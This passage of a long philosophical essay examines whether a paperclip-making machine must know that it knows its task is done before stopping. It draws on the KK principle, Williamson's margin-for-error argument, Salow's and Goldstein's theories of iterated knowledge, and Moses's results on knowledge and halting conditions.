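A programmer might turn the definition directly into code:

```
done():
    return G and knows(done())
```

Suppose that there are 32 good paperclips. The computer checks G and finds that it is true. It then needs the result of `done()` before it can work out `knows(done())`, so it runs `done()` again from the beginning. The second run needs a third, the third needs a fourth, and none of them ever finishes. (On a real computer, the program would eventually run out of memory and crash.)

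If there are only 31 paperclips, the program returns "no", because most programming languages skip the second half of an "and" when the first half is false. But it can never return "yes", so a machine that halts only when `done()` returns "yes" will never halt. Perfect light makes no difference, because the program never gets as far as using it.

On the strict reading, the answer is "no" in every situation, whereas the program gives no answer when G is true. The generous reading avoids both results, because removing situations in rounds gives an answer after five. The makers could do this before switching the machine on, and then replace `done()` with a test for 32 paperclips and perfect light. That test ends because it doesn't refer to `done()`.

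### Which versions are vicious

A goal that requires a fixed number of levels of knowledge doesn't lead to an endless series. For example, the job might be done when G is true and the machine knows G. This definition doesn't refer to itself, so it can't be expanded into further requirements. To know that it has met this goal, the machine would need a second level of knowledge, but the goal doesn't require that.

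Sometimes the task determines how many levels of knowledge are needed. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, both already know that somebody is. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud at all. After the announcement, she knows that he knows. When Bob can't prove that he is muddy the first time their father asks, she works out that he must have seen mud on her. With *k* muddy children, the task needs exactly *k* levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows". These levels are between people rather than within one mind.

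The program's regress is vicious because its first run can't finish until all the later ones have. The self-referring goal's regress is also vicious on the strict reading. On the generous reading it isn't, and neither is the regress from Norm Iteration, because an agent can know G without first knowing that it knows G. Either of these last two regresses can still keep an agent from ever stopping if it needs a separate check for each level of knowledge, since even at one second per check it would never finish. An agent that gains all the levels together can stop at once. How demanding these versions are therefore depends on how rare omega knowledge is, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone has omega knowledge of ordinary facts, such as the number of paperclips on a tray.

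## If an agent knows something, does it know that it knows?

The KK principle says that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. If it is true, omega knowledge is as common as knowledge. A machine that knows it has made 32 good paperclips (G) also knows that it knows G, which is level 2. Applying the principle again gives it level 3, and so on without end.

At the other extreme, *omega sceptics* think people have omega knowledge of almost nothing about the world around them. If they are right, a machine that is allowed to stop only when it has omega knowledge of G might never stop.

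### Evidence that ends inquiry

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defended the KK principle in 1962, when he developed one of the first formal logics of knowledge, and he clarified his case in 1970. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, he meant a strong kind of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for a claim is conclusive if further inquiry can't give someone who has it a reason to stop believing the claim.

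Suppose the machine's evidence for G leaves open the possibility that it doesn't know G. Further inquiry could then, in principle, reveal that it doesn't know G. This would give it a reason to stop believing G, since nobody should believe what they don't know. So the evidence isn't conclusive. Conclusive evidence for G must therefore rule out the possibility that the machine doesn't know G, and this allows the machine to know that it knows G.

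One step in this argument needs more support, because if the machine knows G, no inquiry can reveal that it doesn't. An inquiry could at most produce misleading evidence, such as a false report that the camera is broken. The argument therefore seems to require the machine to have evidence so strong that even misleading evidence could never count against it.

Hintikka accepted that this standard was very high. He claimed only that KK holds for the strong kind of knowledge, which he thought many philosophers had in mind, and he saw this as a problem for them. Drawing on the philosopher of science Karl Popper, he argued that scientists and philosophers should look for evidence that encourages further inquiry, and that conclusive evidence is a "discussion stopper".

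The machine's designers might be glad of a discussion stopper, because conclusive evidence would make further tests pointless, but the camera can't provide it. However many clean counts the machine has made, a customer could still come back with a box of 31, which would be a reason to stop believing G. Hintikka's argument implies that if the machine knew G in this conclusive sense, it would also know that it knew, and so on at every level, but the machine never has that kind of knowledge.

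### Knowing without realising it

Everyday knowledge is less demanding, and people sometimes seem to have it without knowing that they do. *Iterated Knowledge* discusses an examinee who studied English history at school but has forgotten taking the class. If she has to guess the year Queen Elizabeth died, she reliably gets it right. She arguably knows the year, but she doesn't believe she knows it, so she doesn't know she knows it. Similarly, a dog can know that there is food in its bowl without having the concept of knowledge.

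The philosopher Daniel Greco defends KK by treating the examinee's mind as divided into fragments. In one fragment she knows the date, knows that she knows it, and so on, and this fragment guides her guess. In another she doesn't know the date at all, and questions about what she knows tend to activate that one. Goldstein doubts that a defender of KK can explain why these questions would do that. If KK is true, asking whether she knows that she knows the date amounts to asking whether she knows it, so it is unclear why the longer question should activate a different fragment.

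The dog example is less of a problem for a weaker version of KK, on which anyone who knows something is *in a position to know* that they know it. On this version, an agent can have good enough grounds for knowing that it knows something and still fail to do so, because it lacks a concept or has never considered the question.

Whether even the weaker version is true depends partly on what knowledge is. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. Suppose the machine's camera is highly reliable, but the machine has no information about that. A reliabilist can say that the machine knows G but has no way of knowing that it knows. Internalists hold that a knower can tell by reflection alone whether its reasons are good enough, which makes KK much more natural. But an internalist could still reject KK, because reflection might not reveal everything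 about one's own mind.

### The margin-for-error argument

The most influential argument against KK comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. It assumes that knowledge must be safe, meaning that an agent knows something only if it could not easily have believed it falsely. Goldstein's book sets out the argument for someone judging a tree's height by eye, but the same argument applies equally well to a machine judging the size of a heap of paperclips from one photograph.

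Suppose the heap contains 40 paperclips. It could easily have contained 39, and the machine would have formed the same beliefs from a nearly identical photograph. If the machine believed that there weren't 39, its belief could easily have been false, so it can't know that there aren't 39. More generally, the machine's knowledge requires a margin for error of one paperclip, so if it knows that there aren't *k* paperclips in the heap, there aren't *k* + 1 either.

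The machine can surely tell that the heap is larger than some number, say 30. The argument then goes:

1. The machine knows that there aren't 30 paperclips.
2. By KK, it knows that it knows this.
3. It also knows the margin principle, so it knows that if it knows there aren't 30, then there aren't 31.
4. It puts these together and comes to know that there aren't 31.
5. After nine more rounds of the same reasoning, it knows that there aren't 40.

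But there are 40, and nobody can know a falsehood. Something has to go, and Williamson rejects KK.

A similar argument leads to omega scepticism without assuming KK. Suppose the machine has omega knowledge both of the margin principle and of the claim that there aren't 30 in the heap. Omega knowledge includes every further level of knowing that it knows, so the machine can repeat the reasoning and reach the same false conclusion. Therefore, if it has omega knowledge of the margin principle, it can't have omega knowledge of anything about the size of the heap.

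Williamson also argued that people don't always know their own feelings. In his example, a woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, paying close attention all morning to how cold she feels. She can't notice any change over a single millisecond, so if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. Otherwise her belief could easily have been false. If she always knew when she felt cold, then whenever she felt cold, she would still feel cold a millisecond later. She feels cold at dawn, so after some 20 million of these steps she would still feel cold at noon. But she feels hot at noon, so at some point in the morning she must feel cold without knowing it.

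This reasoning extends to any condition that an agent can gain or lose gradually, which plausibly includes knowing something and having a credence of at least 0.99. It therefore threatens the proposal that an agent can satisfy Norm Iteration by having every level of knowledge of its own mind. *The Fragile Estate* (Srinivasan 2013) defends Williamson's argument and treats the issue as largely empirical. This seems right for a machine, since how finely it can detect changes in its own credence depends on how its makers built it.

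Brian Weatherson and Earl Conee object to the argument by proposing that feeling cold is the same state as believing that one feels cold, so the belief can't be false. This may save knowledge of feelings, but both grant that it doesn't save KK, because people can believe that they know something when they don't.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh reject the safety requirement instead. In their example, you drink a glass of pure water next to someone who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have put an undetectable poison in your glass. Neta and Rohrbaugh think you know that the water is pure, although you could easily have believed it falsely. The example is somewhat persuasive, but others may feel that you were merely lucky, like the machine whose counter jammed at 32 above a tray that happened to hold 32 paperclips.

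### The price of each level

Salow's lecture-room example, with its count of 350 and its margin for error of five, puts an exact price on each level. If your count was out by *x*, the range within which you have *n* levels of knowledge is

350 − *x* − 5*n* to 350 + *x* + 5*n*.

Each level widens the range by five at both ends. At the third level, the narrowest range you can have is 335 to 365, even if your count was perfect.

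The same model applies to a machine that must make *at least* 32 paperclips. If it has the same margin and its count is accurate, it has *n* levels of knowledge that there are at least 32 only if the count is at least 32 + 5*n*. It needs a count of 37 for the first level, 42 for the second and 532 for the hundredth. (These figures are probably too low for the higher levels, since larger piles are harder to count and the margin should grow with them.)

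The machine can therefore gain another level by making five more paperclips, but no finite number of paperclips gives it omega knowledge. An accurate count of one million gives it only 199,993 levels. It could easily have miscounted by five, and if it had, it could easily have miscounted by ten. After 199,994 such steps, the chain reaches a situation with only 30 paperclips, which is fewer than the 32 ordered. If the machine had to have omega knowledge before stopping, it would never stop making paperclips.

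With a better camera that had a margin of one, each further level would require only one more paperclip, but the machine would have every level only if the margin were zero. A margin of zero isn't absurd for 32 paperclips laid out in a row, since a decent machine might not easily miscount them. But other things can go wrong gradually, such as the light fading, as in the lamp example, or the lens getting dirty. Sceptics make a similar point about your knowledge that you have hands. There is a long chain of situations between your actual one and one in which your eyes completely mislead you, each only slightly stranger than the one before.

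It is harder to believe that every such chain matters. Salow applies his model only to numbers fairly close to the count, because people also know things that they didn't learn by counting, such as that a large lecture room holds more than ten people. A machine that had counted a million paperclips could tell from the weight of the pile that there were more than 30. Scales have a margin for error too, but that is not a very convincing objection when the chain has 199,994 steps.

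However, a limit on levels of knowledge may help to solve an old paradox. A teacher announces that there will be a surprise exam next term. Her pupils reason that it can't be on the last day, because they would expect it the evening before. With that day ruled out, it can't be on the second-to-last day either, and so on back to the start of term. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each step relies on knowing that the previous step works, so the pupils need more levels of knowledge the further back they go. If there is a limit to these levels, they can rule out only the last few days. If this is the right solution, it is some evidence against KK, which implies that there is no limit.

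### How KK's defenders reply

Several defenders of KK ask what is normal rather than what could easily have happened. Robert Stalnaker and Greco, among others, connect knowledge with carrying information. A state carries the information that something is true only if it is normally true when the state occurs. For example, a fuel gauge that reads "full" carries the information that the tank is full if the tank is normally full when the gauge reads that way.

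Goldstein, who rejects KK, also prefers normality and supports it with an example. Betty bets a hundred dollars that a fair coin will land heads. It lands heads at noon, but she won't see the result until one o'clock. At noon, she could easily be sad when she sees it. Since the coin landed heads, if she were sad, she would be sad about winning. If we judge what could easily happen by what would happen in slightly different circumstances, it seems that Betty could easily be sad about winning. Then she wouldn't know that she won't be sad about winning, but obviously she does know this.

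Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese developed a simple account of normality on which the situations an agent can't rule out are exactly those at least as normal as its actual situation. In any of those situations, the agent would know at least as much as it actually does, which guarantees KK.

To apply this account to the paperclip count, we can treat all errors of up to five as equally normal and larger errors as less and less normal. If the machine's count is accurate, it knows at every level that it hasn't miscounted by more than five. A count of 37 then gives it omega knowledge that there are at least 32 paperclips. But the account also implies that if the machine has miscounted by exactly seven, it knows that it hasn't miscounted by eight. That leaves no margin for error, and it is hard to see how the machine could distinguish such similar errors. Jeremy Goodman and Salow have also developed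 an account on which agents can rule out only situations that are *significantly* less normal than their own. Many insignificant differences can add up to a significant one, so the chains return and KK fails. Appealing to normality therefore allows KK to hold but doesn't establish it.

Nilanjan Das and Salow defend KK by appealing to how people learn about their own minds. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you usually answer by looking out of the window, not by introspecting. Similarly, a machine could find out whether it knows that there are 32 paperclips by looking at the tray again. Its knowledge that it knows would then come from the same evidence as its knowledge of the number of paperclips, even if it knew nothing about the reliability of its camera. Das and Salow use this idea to reconcile a version of KK with reliabilism. A machine with a jammed counter would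 wrongly conclude that it knew, but this isn't a counterexample, since KK only applies to agents that do know.

KK's defenders also appeal to language. Greco points out that it is hard to make sense of someone who grants that Jane knows that she knows that she knows what time the movie starts, but asks whether she knows that she knows that she knows that she knows it. The length of the question can't be the only problem, because it is easy to ask whether Alex knows that Billie knows that Carrie knows that Danny knows the time. If KK is true, the question about Jane has no real content, because anyone who has the first three levels of knowledge also has the fourth.

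KK would also explain why it sounds odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it's raining", since nobody could know such a remark to be true. Fawell, in *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK*, tries to undermine this explanation, and *Unknowability and infelicity* (2025) challenges its assumption that a remark sounds wrong because nobody could know it. Language can also count against KK. Hawthorne and Goldstein (2024), in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, describe Dudley, who denies that he has 100 levels of knowledge of some claim. If KK were true, they argue, he would know that he had them and so wouldn't deny it. Greco might reply that the denial comes from a different fragment of Dudley's mind. Judgements about such sentences probably can't settle the matter, because so few people ever have a reason to say them.

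### Three positions in between

Goldstein rejects both KK and omega scepticism. He develops three theories on which people can know something without having omega knowledge of it, but still have omega knowledge of many ordinary facts. He leaves readers to decide which, if any, to accept, but argues that they should accept at most one, because each has its own drawbacks and all three have the same main benefit.

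Salow works out how each theory might treat his lecture-room example. Applying his versions to the paperclips gives the accurate counts that the machine needs in order to know that there are at least 32. The KK row uses the simple account of normality.

| Theory | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of five | 37 | 42 | 47 | No finite count |
| KK | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
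| Reflective Luminosity | 37 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Fragility | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Variable Margins | 37 | 41 | 45 | 57 |

*Reflective Luminosity* is the principle that if you know that you know something, you have omega knowledge of it, meaning that you also know that you know that you know it, and so on without end. The principle allows you to know something without knowing that you know it, as the forgetful examinee does. It also explains why three levels of knowledge seem no different from four, since anyone who has the second level has all the later ones. Goldstein suggests that the first level might come from quick judgement and the second from slower reflection.

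One objection to this theory is that the margin-for-error argument applies again one level up. If the machine knows that it knows the margin principle, then it can't know that it knows anything about the size of the heap. Goldstein replies that the margin principle holds in normal cases but has exceptions, so nobody can know that they know it. Anyone who thinks that the principle follows from the concept of knowledge will find this hard to accept. Salow's version of the theory also looks artificial. A machine that has miscounted by 10 knows that its error is at most 10, but if it had miscounted by 11, it would know only that its error was at most 16.

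*Fragility* is the principle that if you know something, you may lack omega knowledge of it, but you can't know that you lack it. In Salow's version, an agent whose count is off by no more than five has omega knowledge of whatever it knows about the number. For larger errors, the fixed margin applies again. Suppose the machine counts 43 paperclips when there are 37. It is off by six, so it knows only that its count is within 11 of the right number, and hence that there are at least 32. It doesn't know that it knows this, but it can't rule out that its count was accurate, in which case it would have omega knowledge of it.

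Fragility therefore matches KK when things go well and allows KK to fail when they go badly. The drawback is a sudden drop in what the agent knows between the two cases. A machine that has miscounted by five knows that its error is at most five, but if it had miscounted by six, it would know only that its error was at most 11. Goldstein's *Fragile Knowledge* defends a weaker version, on which you can't know something while knowing that you don't know that you know it. Theories with a margin for error can adopt this version without giving up the margin, but it doesn't by itself give anyone omega knowledge.

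*Variable Margins* keeps a margin for error everywhere but lets its size vary. If the margins for judging a tree's height are one foot, then half a foot, then a quarter, and so on, each is greater than zero, but their sum never exceeds two feet, however many are added. A person can therefore have omega knowledge that the tree is within two feet of its apparent height.

But paperclips come in whole numbers, so the margins can't keep shrinking in this way. If every margin is at least one paperclip, the chain will eventually reach any number, however small. In Salow's version, the margin starts at five and shrinks as the error grows, reaching zero when the error is 25. (He says that an accurate count of 350 gives omega knowledge that there are between 335 and 365 people, but the margins he lists give a range of 325 to 375, and the 57 in the table follows from them.) The machine then has omega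 knowledge only because it has no margin for large errors, which one might expect it to be worst at judging.

Goldstein acknowledges another problem for Variable Margins and Fragility. On both theories, omega knowledge differs from any fixed number of levels of knowledge, so it is puzzling that people so rarely ask whether someone has two levels or three. Salow has argued elsewhere that only Fragility fits naturally into a broader theory of knowledge as normality, and that Fragility has few clear advantages over accepting KK.

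### Are more levels worth having?

The choice between these theories matters less if the extra levels of knowledge have no value. Suppose you count 350 people, and Salow's oracle tells you that you didn't miscount by anything from one to five. You then have many more levels of knowledge that there are at most 355 people, because the oracle has ruled out 351 to 355, the intermediate possibilities that linked 350 to 356. But relying on there being at most 355 is no safer than before, because the oracle hasn't ruled out 356 itself.

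Salow shows that, for any situation, we can construct an announcement that rules out exactly the possibilities in which you would know less than you do now. If the announcement is completely trustworthy and leaves your existing knowledge intact, it turns everything you know into omega knowledge.

He compares this with skydiving, which is safe only if both the main parachute and the backup work. Even if both of yours work, one could easily have been faulty, so you are safe but not *safely* safe. A third parachute would fix this and make you safer. But suppose a guardian angel removes every pack in which exactly one parachute is faulty. If both your parachutes work, you are now safely safe, because you couldn't easily have had a pack with one faulty parachute. But the angel leaves the packs in which both are faulty, so your jump is no safer.

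A designer could make the same mistake with the paperclip machine. Suppose the designer requires it to have 100 levels of knowledge that there are at least 32 paperclips, as a precaution against miscounting. An engineer could add a device that discards every tray the machine has miscounted by one to five. If the machine accurately counts 37 and knows enough about the device, it will have the 100 levels. But the device lets through every tray miscounted by six or more, including a tray of 31 paperclips counted as 37.

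An obvious objection is that the oracle's answer should make you doubt your count, because it rules out many of the possibilities in which you were nearly right and none of those in which you were badly wrong. Salow considers this objection by assigning probabilities to the possible numbers of people, using a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 350. On his figures, the probability that there are between 345 and 355 people starts at about 91.9%. The oracle's answer would reduce it to about 61%, and you might well no longer know that the number is in that range.

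He therefore changes the question, so that you now ask the oracle whether you counted too many people and whether you miscounted by one to seven. It answers no to both. The only remaining possibilities are that there are 350 people, which had an original probability of 12.5%, and that there are 358 or more, which had an original probability of 0.8%. The probability that there are between 345 and 355 people rises to 12.5 / (12.5 + 0.8), or about 94.0%. The answers therefore give you no reason to abandon your original belief, and you again gain many levels of knowledge that there are 350 people.

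You also gain those many extra levels of knowledge of everything that follows, including that there are at most 355 people. Yet Salow's figures imply that the probability of this claim has fallen from about 96.0% to 94.0%, because the oracle ruled out all the possibilities below 350.

Salow presented the argument to the Metaphysics and Epistemology Group at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in February 2025, and the *Journal of Philosophy* has accepted the paper. Its main target is the idea that more levels make for better knowledge. Williamson and Moritz Schulz, for example, have suggested that an agent needs more levels before acting when more is at stake. Goldstein sees no use for counting finite levels, but he gives omega knowledge a special role. In one of his examples, Hugo knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but he is offered only a jellybean for saying so and will get a painful shock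 if he is wrong. Goldstein would say that Hugo should keep quiet because he lacks omega knowledge.

Salow replies that, on all three of Goldstein's theories, suitable oracles can turn ordinary knowledge into omega knowledge, again without making it a better basis for action. A simpler explanation of Hugo's silence is that even a small chance of a shock outweighs a jellybean. Salow also thinks this supports KK, because KK would explain why extra levels of knowledge are no improvement.

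Some knowledge does seem better than other knowledge, though. To explain the difference, Salow thinks it more promising to ask how much worse conditions could have been before you no longer knew than to ask how confident you are. An unreliable oracle that seemed trustworthy could make you more confident without improving your knowledge. With an accurate count of 42, the machine can know there are at least 32 paperclips even if it might have miscounted by ten, whereas an accurate count of 37 allows for an error of only five. By this measure, making five more paperclips improves the machine's knowledge and installing the discarding device doesn't.

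### Double-checking

People often check things that they already seem to know. A man who locked his front door a minute ago may go back to try the handle, and it isn't obvious what he hopes to gain if he already knows that it is locked. According to Salow, Elise Woodard and Christopher Willard-Kyle both hold that such people can sensibly aim to know that they know. Christoph Kelp considers this one of the most obvious candidates for an aim of inquiry beyond knowledge, but argues that inquiry does not aim at it.

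It is hard to tell from ordinary cases who is right, because a check that adds a level usually brings other benefits too. Suppose the machine accurately counts 37 paperclips with a margin of five, then counts them again with a better camera that reduces the margin to two. It now knows that it knows there are at least 32, since the second level requires a count of only 36. But it is also less likely to be wrong. The oracle, by contrast, adds only levels. If the machine had a good reason to recount before hearing from the oracle, it still has one afterwards, which suggests that the extra level wasn't what made the recount worthwhile. Woodard could accept this about many cases, since she thinks double-checking can also make people more certain, more sensitive to error and better able to withstand misleading evidence.

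Knowing that one knows can still be useful when a decision depends on it. The forgetful examinee would benefit from finding out how much history she knows before she enters a quiz for money. A machine might need to find out whether its camera gives it knowledge before it decides whether to order a new one. Further levels, such as knowing that one knows that one knows, would rarely make any difference.

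Double-checking might also restore an agent's knowledge of a fact, instead of adding the knowledge that it knows. Weatherson's chapter *Inquiry* (2024) defends a theory on which what people know can depend on their interests. On this theory, the man at the door might know that it is locked when he has little to lose, but not when he has left a fortune inside. If he goes back to check, he is trying to gain ordinary knowledge that the door is locked. Weatherson admits that many people find it implausible for knowledge to depend on interests that have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

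He also argues that people should not always maximise expected utility in close calls, because a better theory of choice would account for the resources that deliberation uses. The machine's hundredth test is a close call. Even if running the test uses no resources, the machine may use more resources deciding whether to run it than the test could save.

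## Can an agent stop at the right time without knowing that it knows?

The solution posted with *A Little Puzzle about Termination* does not use the KK principle. The machine only has to *be* p certain of G, the claim that it has made 32 good paperclips. Its makers built this test into it, so it halts when it reaches that certainty, whether or not it knows that it has.

One reader of the post wrote the test as a line for the machine's main loop: "if P(G) > p then terminate". This is a halting condition, a test built into an agent that makes it stop when the test is true. If p is 0.99, the first clean count raises the stored value of P(G) above 0.99, and the program ends when it next reaches the line. It never calculates a credence about its credence. A float valve in a cistern shuts off the water in much the same way, without checking how accurately it has measured the level.

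Another reader could not see how being p certain differs from knowing that one is p certain. If a scientist runs a test and gets a statistically significant result, it seems odd to ask both whether she is certain to that degree and whether she knows that she is.

The solution explains how the machine can stop, but the machine's makers also want it to stop at the right time, when there are 32 good paperclips on the tray. To do this reliably, the machine might after all need to know that they are there, and then to know that it knows. Computer scientists who study distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work together by exchanging messages, have stated this question precisely.

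### What an agent must know in order to act

An agent's *local state* is all the information inside it that can affect its next action. Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* gives the example of a poker player, whose local state might consist of her cards, the bets and other cards she has seen, and whatever she knows about her opponents' strategies. If she forgets some of the bets, they are no longer part of her local state. The paperclip machine's local state is the contents of its memory, including its count and its credence. The paperclips are not part of it, because they can affect the machine's actions only through the camera.

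*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) defines an agent as knowing a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation in which the agent has the same local state. If the machine's memory could have exactly its present contents while the tray held only 31 paperclips, the machine does not know that there are 32.

An agent can have this kind of knowledge without thinking. When the switch of a bedside lamp is off, the switch "knows" that the lamp is not lit, because the lamp is unlit in every possible situation where the switch is off. But if the bulb can burn out, the switch does not "know" that the lamp is lit when the switch is on. This is an odd way to talk about a switch, but it is useful to engineers, who have to make sure that even a ten-line program with no thoughts or doubts has the information it needs when it acts.

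Moses used this definition to prove what he calls the Knowledge of Preconditions principle:

If an agent performs an action only when a claim is true, it performs the action only when it knows the claim is true.

The principle covers actions that depend entirely on the agent's local state, so that the agent always does the same thing in the same state. (Moses calls these "conscious" actions, but they do not require consciousness.)

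To prove this by contradiction, suppose the machine stops only when G is true, but on some occasion stops without knowing G. Since it doesn't know G, there is a possible situation in which it has the same local state and G is false. Stopping depends only on its local state, so it stops in that situation too. This contradicts the assumption that it stops only when G is true.

Moses illustrates the principle with a cash machine that must pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but today the machine can't contact the bank, so it turns her away. The bank's rule mentions only the customer's account, not what the machine knows. But with the line down, the machine would be in the same local state if Alice had no money. If it paid her now, it would also pay her in that case, so it can follow the rule only by refusing.

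The principle looks a lot like Goldstein's Norm Iteration. But Goldstein's principle is about permission, and a philosopher unconvinced by his examples can reject it. Moses proved a theorem about any agent that never breaks its rule, including agents with no concept of permission.

The theorem doesn't imply that an agent with the right knowledge will act. The program `done()`, for example, ran forever even when perfect light gave the machine every level of knowledge of G. Moses therefore says that designers must get the necessary knowledge to the agent and make sure the agent detects it. The agent detects it by checking a halting condition.

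### Why all the levels come together

We can apply the theorem to its own conclusion. If the machine stops only when G is true, it stops only when it knows G. Knowing G is then also a condition for stopping, so the machine stops only when it knows that it knows G. Repeating the argument gives the same endless series as before, but now the theorem proves each step.

For a single agent, however, the later steps add nothing. Suppose the machine knows G, and call its local state S. By definition, G is true in every possible situation in which the machine's local state is S. The machine therefore knows G in each of those situations, by the same definition. Since it knows G in every situation with local state S, it knows that it knows G. Repeating the argument gives the third level and every level after it.

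The hundredth level needs no extra test, memory or time. It is another way of saying that state S never occurs without 32 good paperclips on the tray. If the machine later erases its count and so leaves state S, it may lose its knowledge of G, but then it loses every level at once.

If the machine doesn't know G, it also knows that it doesn't, because whether it knows G depends only on its local state. By the theorem, a machine can obey the designer's instruction to "stop only if the task is done, and keep working only if it is not" only if it always knows whether the task is done. If it might reach a local state compatible with both a finished and an unfinished tray, no program can obey the instruction, and the designer will have to give up one half of it.

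A threshold goal is easier to know about than G, because the machine's credence is part of its local state. If the stored number is at least 0.99 in one situation, it is at least 0.99 in every situation with the same local state. So as soon as the machine's credence reaches 0.99, the machine knows that it has, knows that it knows, and so on. The reader who saw no gap between being p certain and knowing it was right about this machine, if "know" has Moses's meaning. The posted solution is also right, since the halting condition depends on the number, not on any knowledge about it.

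The argument in the post relied on the possibility that the machine might misread its own credence. Suppose a fault changes the stored number from 0.9 to 0.99, which meets the halting condition, so the machine stops. In Moses's sense it knows what number it has stored, but it doesn't know whether its evidence supports that number. The fault can make the machine stop too early, as a dirty lens can. Better memory would fix this, but further levels of knowledge about the stored number would not help.

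### Two meanings of "know"

This proof establishes a version of the KK principle, whereas Williamson's argument from margins for error is against it. The two don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Williamson's kind depends on what is true in *similar* situations, and a chain of heaps, each similar to the next, can lead from 40 paperclips to 10. Moses considers only situations with *exactly the same* local state. If one state is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, then all three are the same. The proof that knowing implies knowing that one knows depends on this.

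Moses's definition is looser than the everyday notion of knowledge in one way and stricter in another. Suppose that every photograph of 40 paperclips differs by at least one pixel from every photograph of any other number. A machine with such a photograph in its memory then knows that there are 40, even if its program is too crude to count them. Halpern and Moses accept that, on this sort of definition, an agent need not be aware of its knowledge or compute anything to get it, though they add that definitions accounting for an agent's computing power suit some purposes better. The definition is stricter because an agent doesn't know a fact if the fact is false in even one possible situation where the agent has the same local state, however far-fetched that situation is.

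It would be a mistake to combine the two notions and infer that hardly any machine can stop correctly. That inference takes from Moses the conclusion that a machine that always stops correctly must have every level of knowledge, and from the omega sceptics the claim that hardly anyone has every level. The lamp example shows the error, because in fair light the machine knew that there were 32 paperclips but didn't know that it knew.

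Suppose the makers connect a light sensor directly to the machine's halting switch, without sending the reading to the part that forms beliefs. They set the switch to stop the machine in fair, good or perfect light. In the example there are 32 paperclips in all three cases, so the machine never stops wrongly. But when it stops in fair light, it has only one level of knowledge, in the everyday sense the example was meant to capture, so it stops at the right time without knowing that it knows.

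Moses's theorem doesn't apply to this everyday kind of knowledge. The theorem requires an agent to act the same way in every situation it can't rule out. In fair light, the machine stops even though it can't rule out that the light is poor, and in poor light it would not have stopped. Under Moses's definition, the sensor's reading is part of the machine's local state, so in fair light the machine has every level of knowledge. Both accounts describe the same machine, and its makers don't have to add anything to it under either one.

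Theories of planning, which study how an agent can choose its actions in advance, also tend to require only one level of knowledge. An agent with incomplete information must know that its plan will end in success, and at each branch it must know which way to go. For a machine that can count reliably, "count the paperclips, make another if there are fewer than 32, and repeat" is a plan of this kind. The machine doesn't have to know that it knows the plan will work.

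### When the machine can never know

Moses's strict definition of knowledge is a problem for the machine with the fallible camera. A bad batch could have produced all the clean counts the machine has stored, however many there are, so the machine never knows G in Moses's sense. By his theorem, if it obeys the rule "stop only if there are 32 good paperclips", it never stops.

The machine never reaches the first level, for the same reason that no finite number of counts could raise its credence to 1. Its failure therefore has nothing to do with further levels.

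The designer could leave the camera's errors out of the list of possible situations. What an agent knows depends on that list as well as on its local state, as the lamp switch showed. In the model, the machine would then know G after one clean count, but a real tray could still hold 31 paperclips.

A more honest response is to change the rule. Moses mentions a legal system that must jail only guilty people. By his theorem, its judges would have to *know* that each person they jailed was guilty, and in his strict sense of the word they rarely could. Actual courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which roughly means a very high probability of guilt. The machine's makers could similarly require that G be true with probability at least p when the machine stops.

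Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, worked out what such a rule requires of an agent's credences. They define an agent's credence in a claim as the probability of the claim given the agent's local state. Their main theorem, applied to the machine, is:

probability that G is true when the machine stops = the machine's average credence in G when it stops

The average covers every history in which the machine stops, each weighted by its probability. To see why the theorem holds, we can group these histories by the machine's local state when it stops. Within each group, the machine's credence is by definition the probability that G is true, so averaging the credence over the groups gives the overall probability that G is true.

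The threshold goal therefore works. If the machine stops only when its credence in G is at least 0.99, its average credence on stopping is at least 0.99, so G is true at least 99% of the time when it stops. The theorem doesn't involve credences about credences.

An agent can be right often enough when it stops without reaching the threshold every time, although reaching it every time is sufficient. Suppose that 990 out of every 1,000 batches are good. A gauge gives a perfect score to 100 of the good batches and an ordinary score to the other 900 batches, and the machine stops after one reading whatever the score. Its credence that the batch is good is 1 after a perfect score and 890/900, or about 0.989, after an ordinary one. The machine is right 99% of the time, although its credence is below 0.99 in nine out of ten cases. Zamir and Moses prove that the share of occasions on which an agent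 reaches the threshold can be as small as we like, but not zero.

An agent that is usually right when it stops must still be fairly confident most of the time. If G is true with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent stops, then with probability at least 1 − ε, its credence in G when it stops is at least 1 − ε. For a success rate of 99%, ε is 0.1, so the agent's credence must be at least 90% at least 90% of the times it stops. For a success rate of 99.99%, both figures rise to 99%. Zamir and Moses say that such an agent "probably approximately" knows.

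These results need a condition, because an agent's choice of action can affect whether a claim is true. In one of their examples, an agent does one of two things at random, each with probability one half. Its credence in the claim that it won't do the first is 0.5, but the claim is false whenever it does the first. This can't happen if the agent's local state determines what it does, or if the claim is about how things already stand. The machine's halting condition fits the first case and G fits the second, so the makers needn't worry about this.

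The makers should worry more about whether the number in the machine's memory is the credence that the theorem refers to. The machine that wrongly assumed its tests were independent would meet a threshold of 0.9999 by its own figures but be right less often than that. Being p certain is therefore enough for the machine to be right with probability p only if its credences are accurate. The makers should study its camera and its assumptions to check this.

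### Two generals and a messenger

Levels of knowledge can matter when two agents have to act together. In a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but if only one attacks, it will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too.

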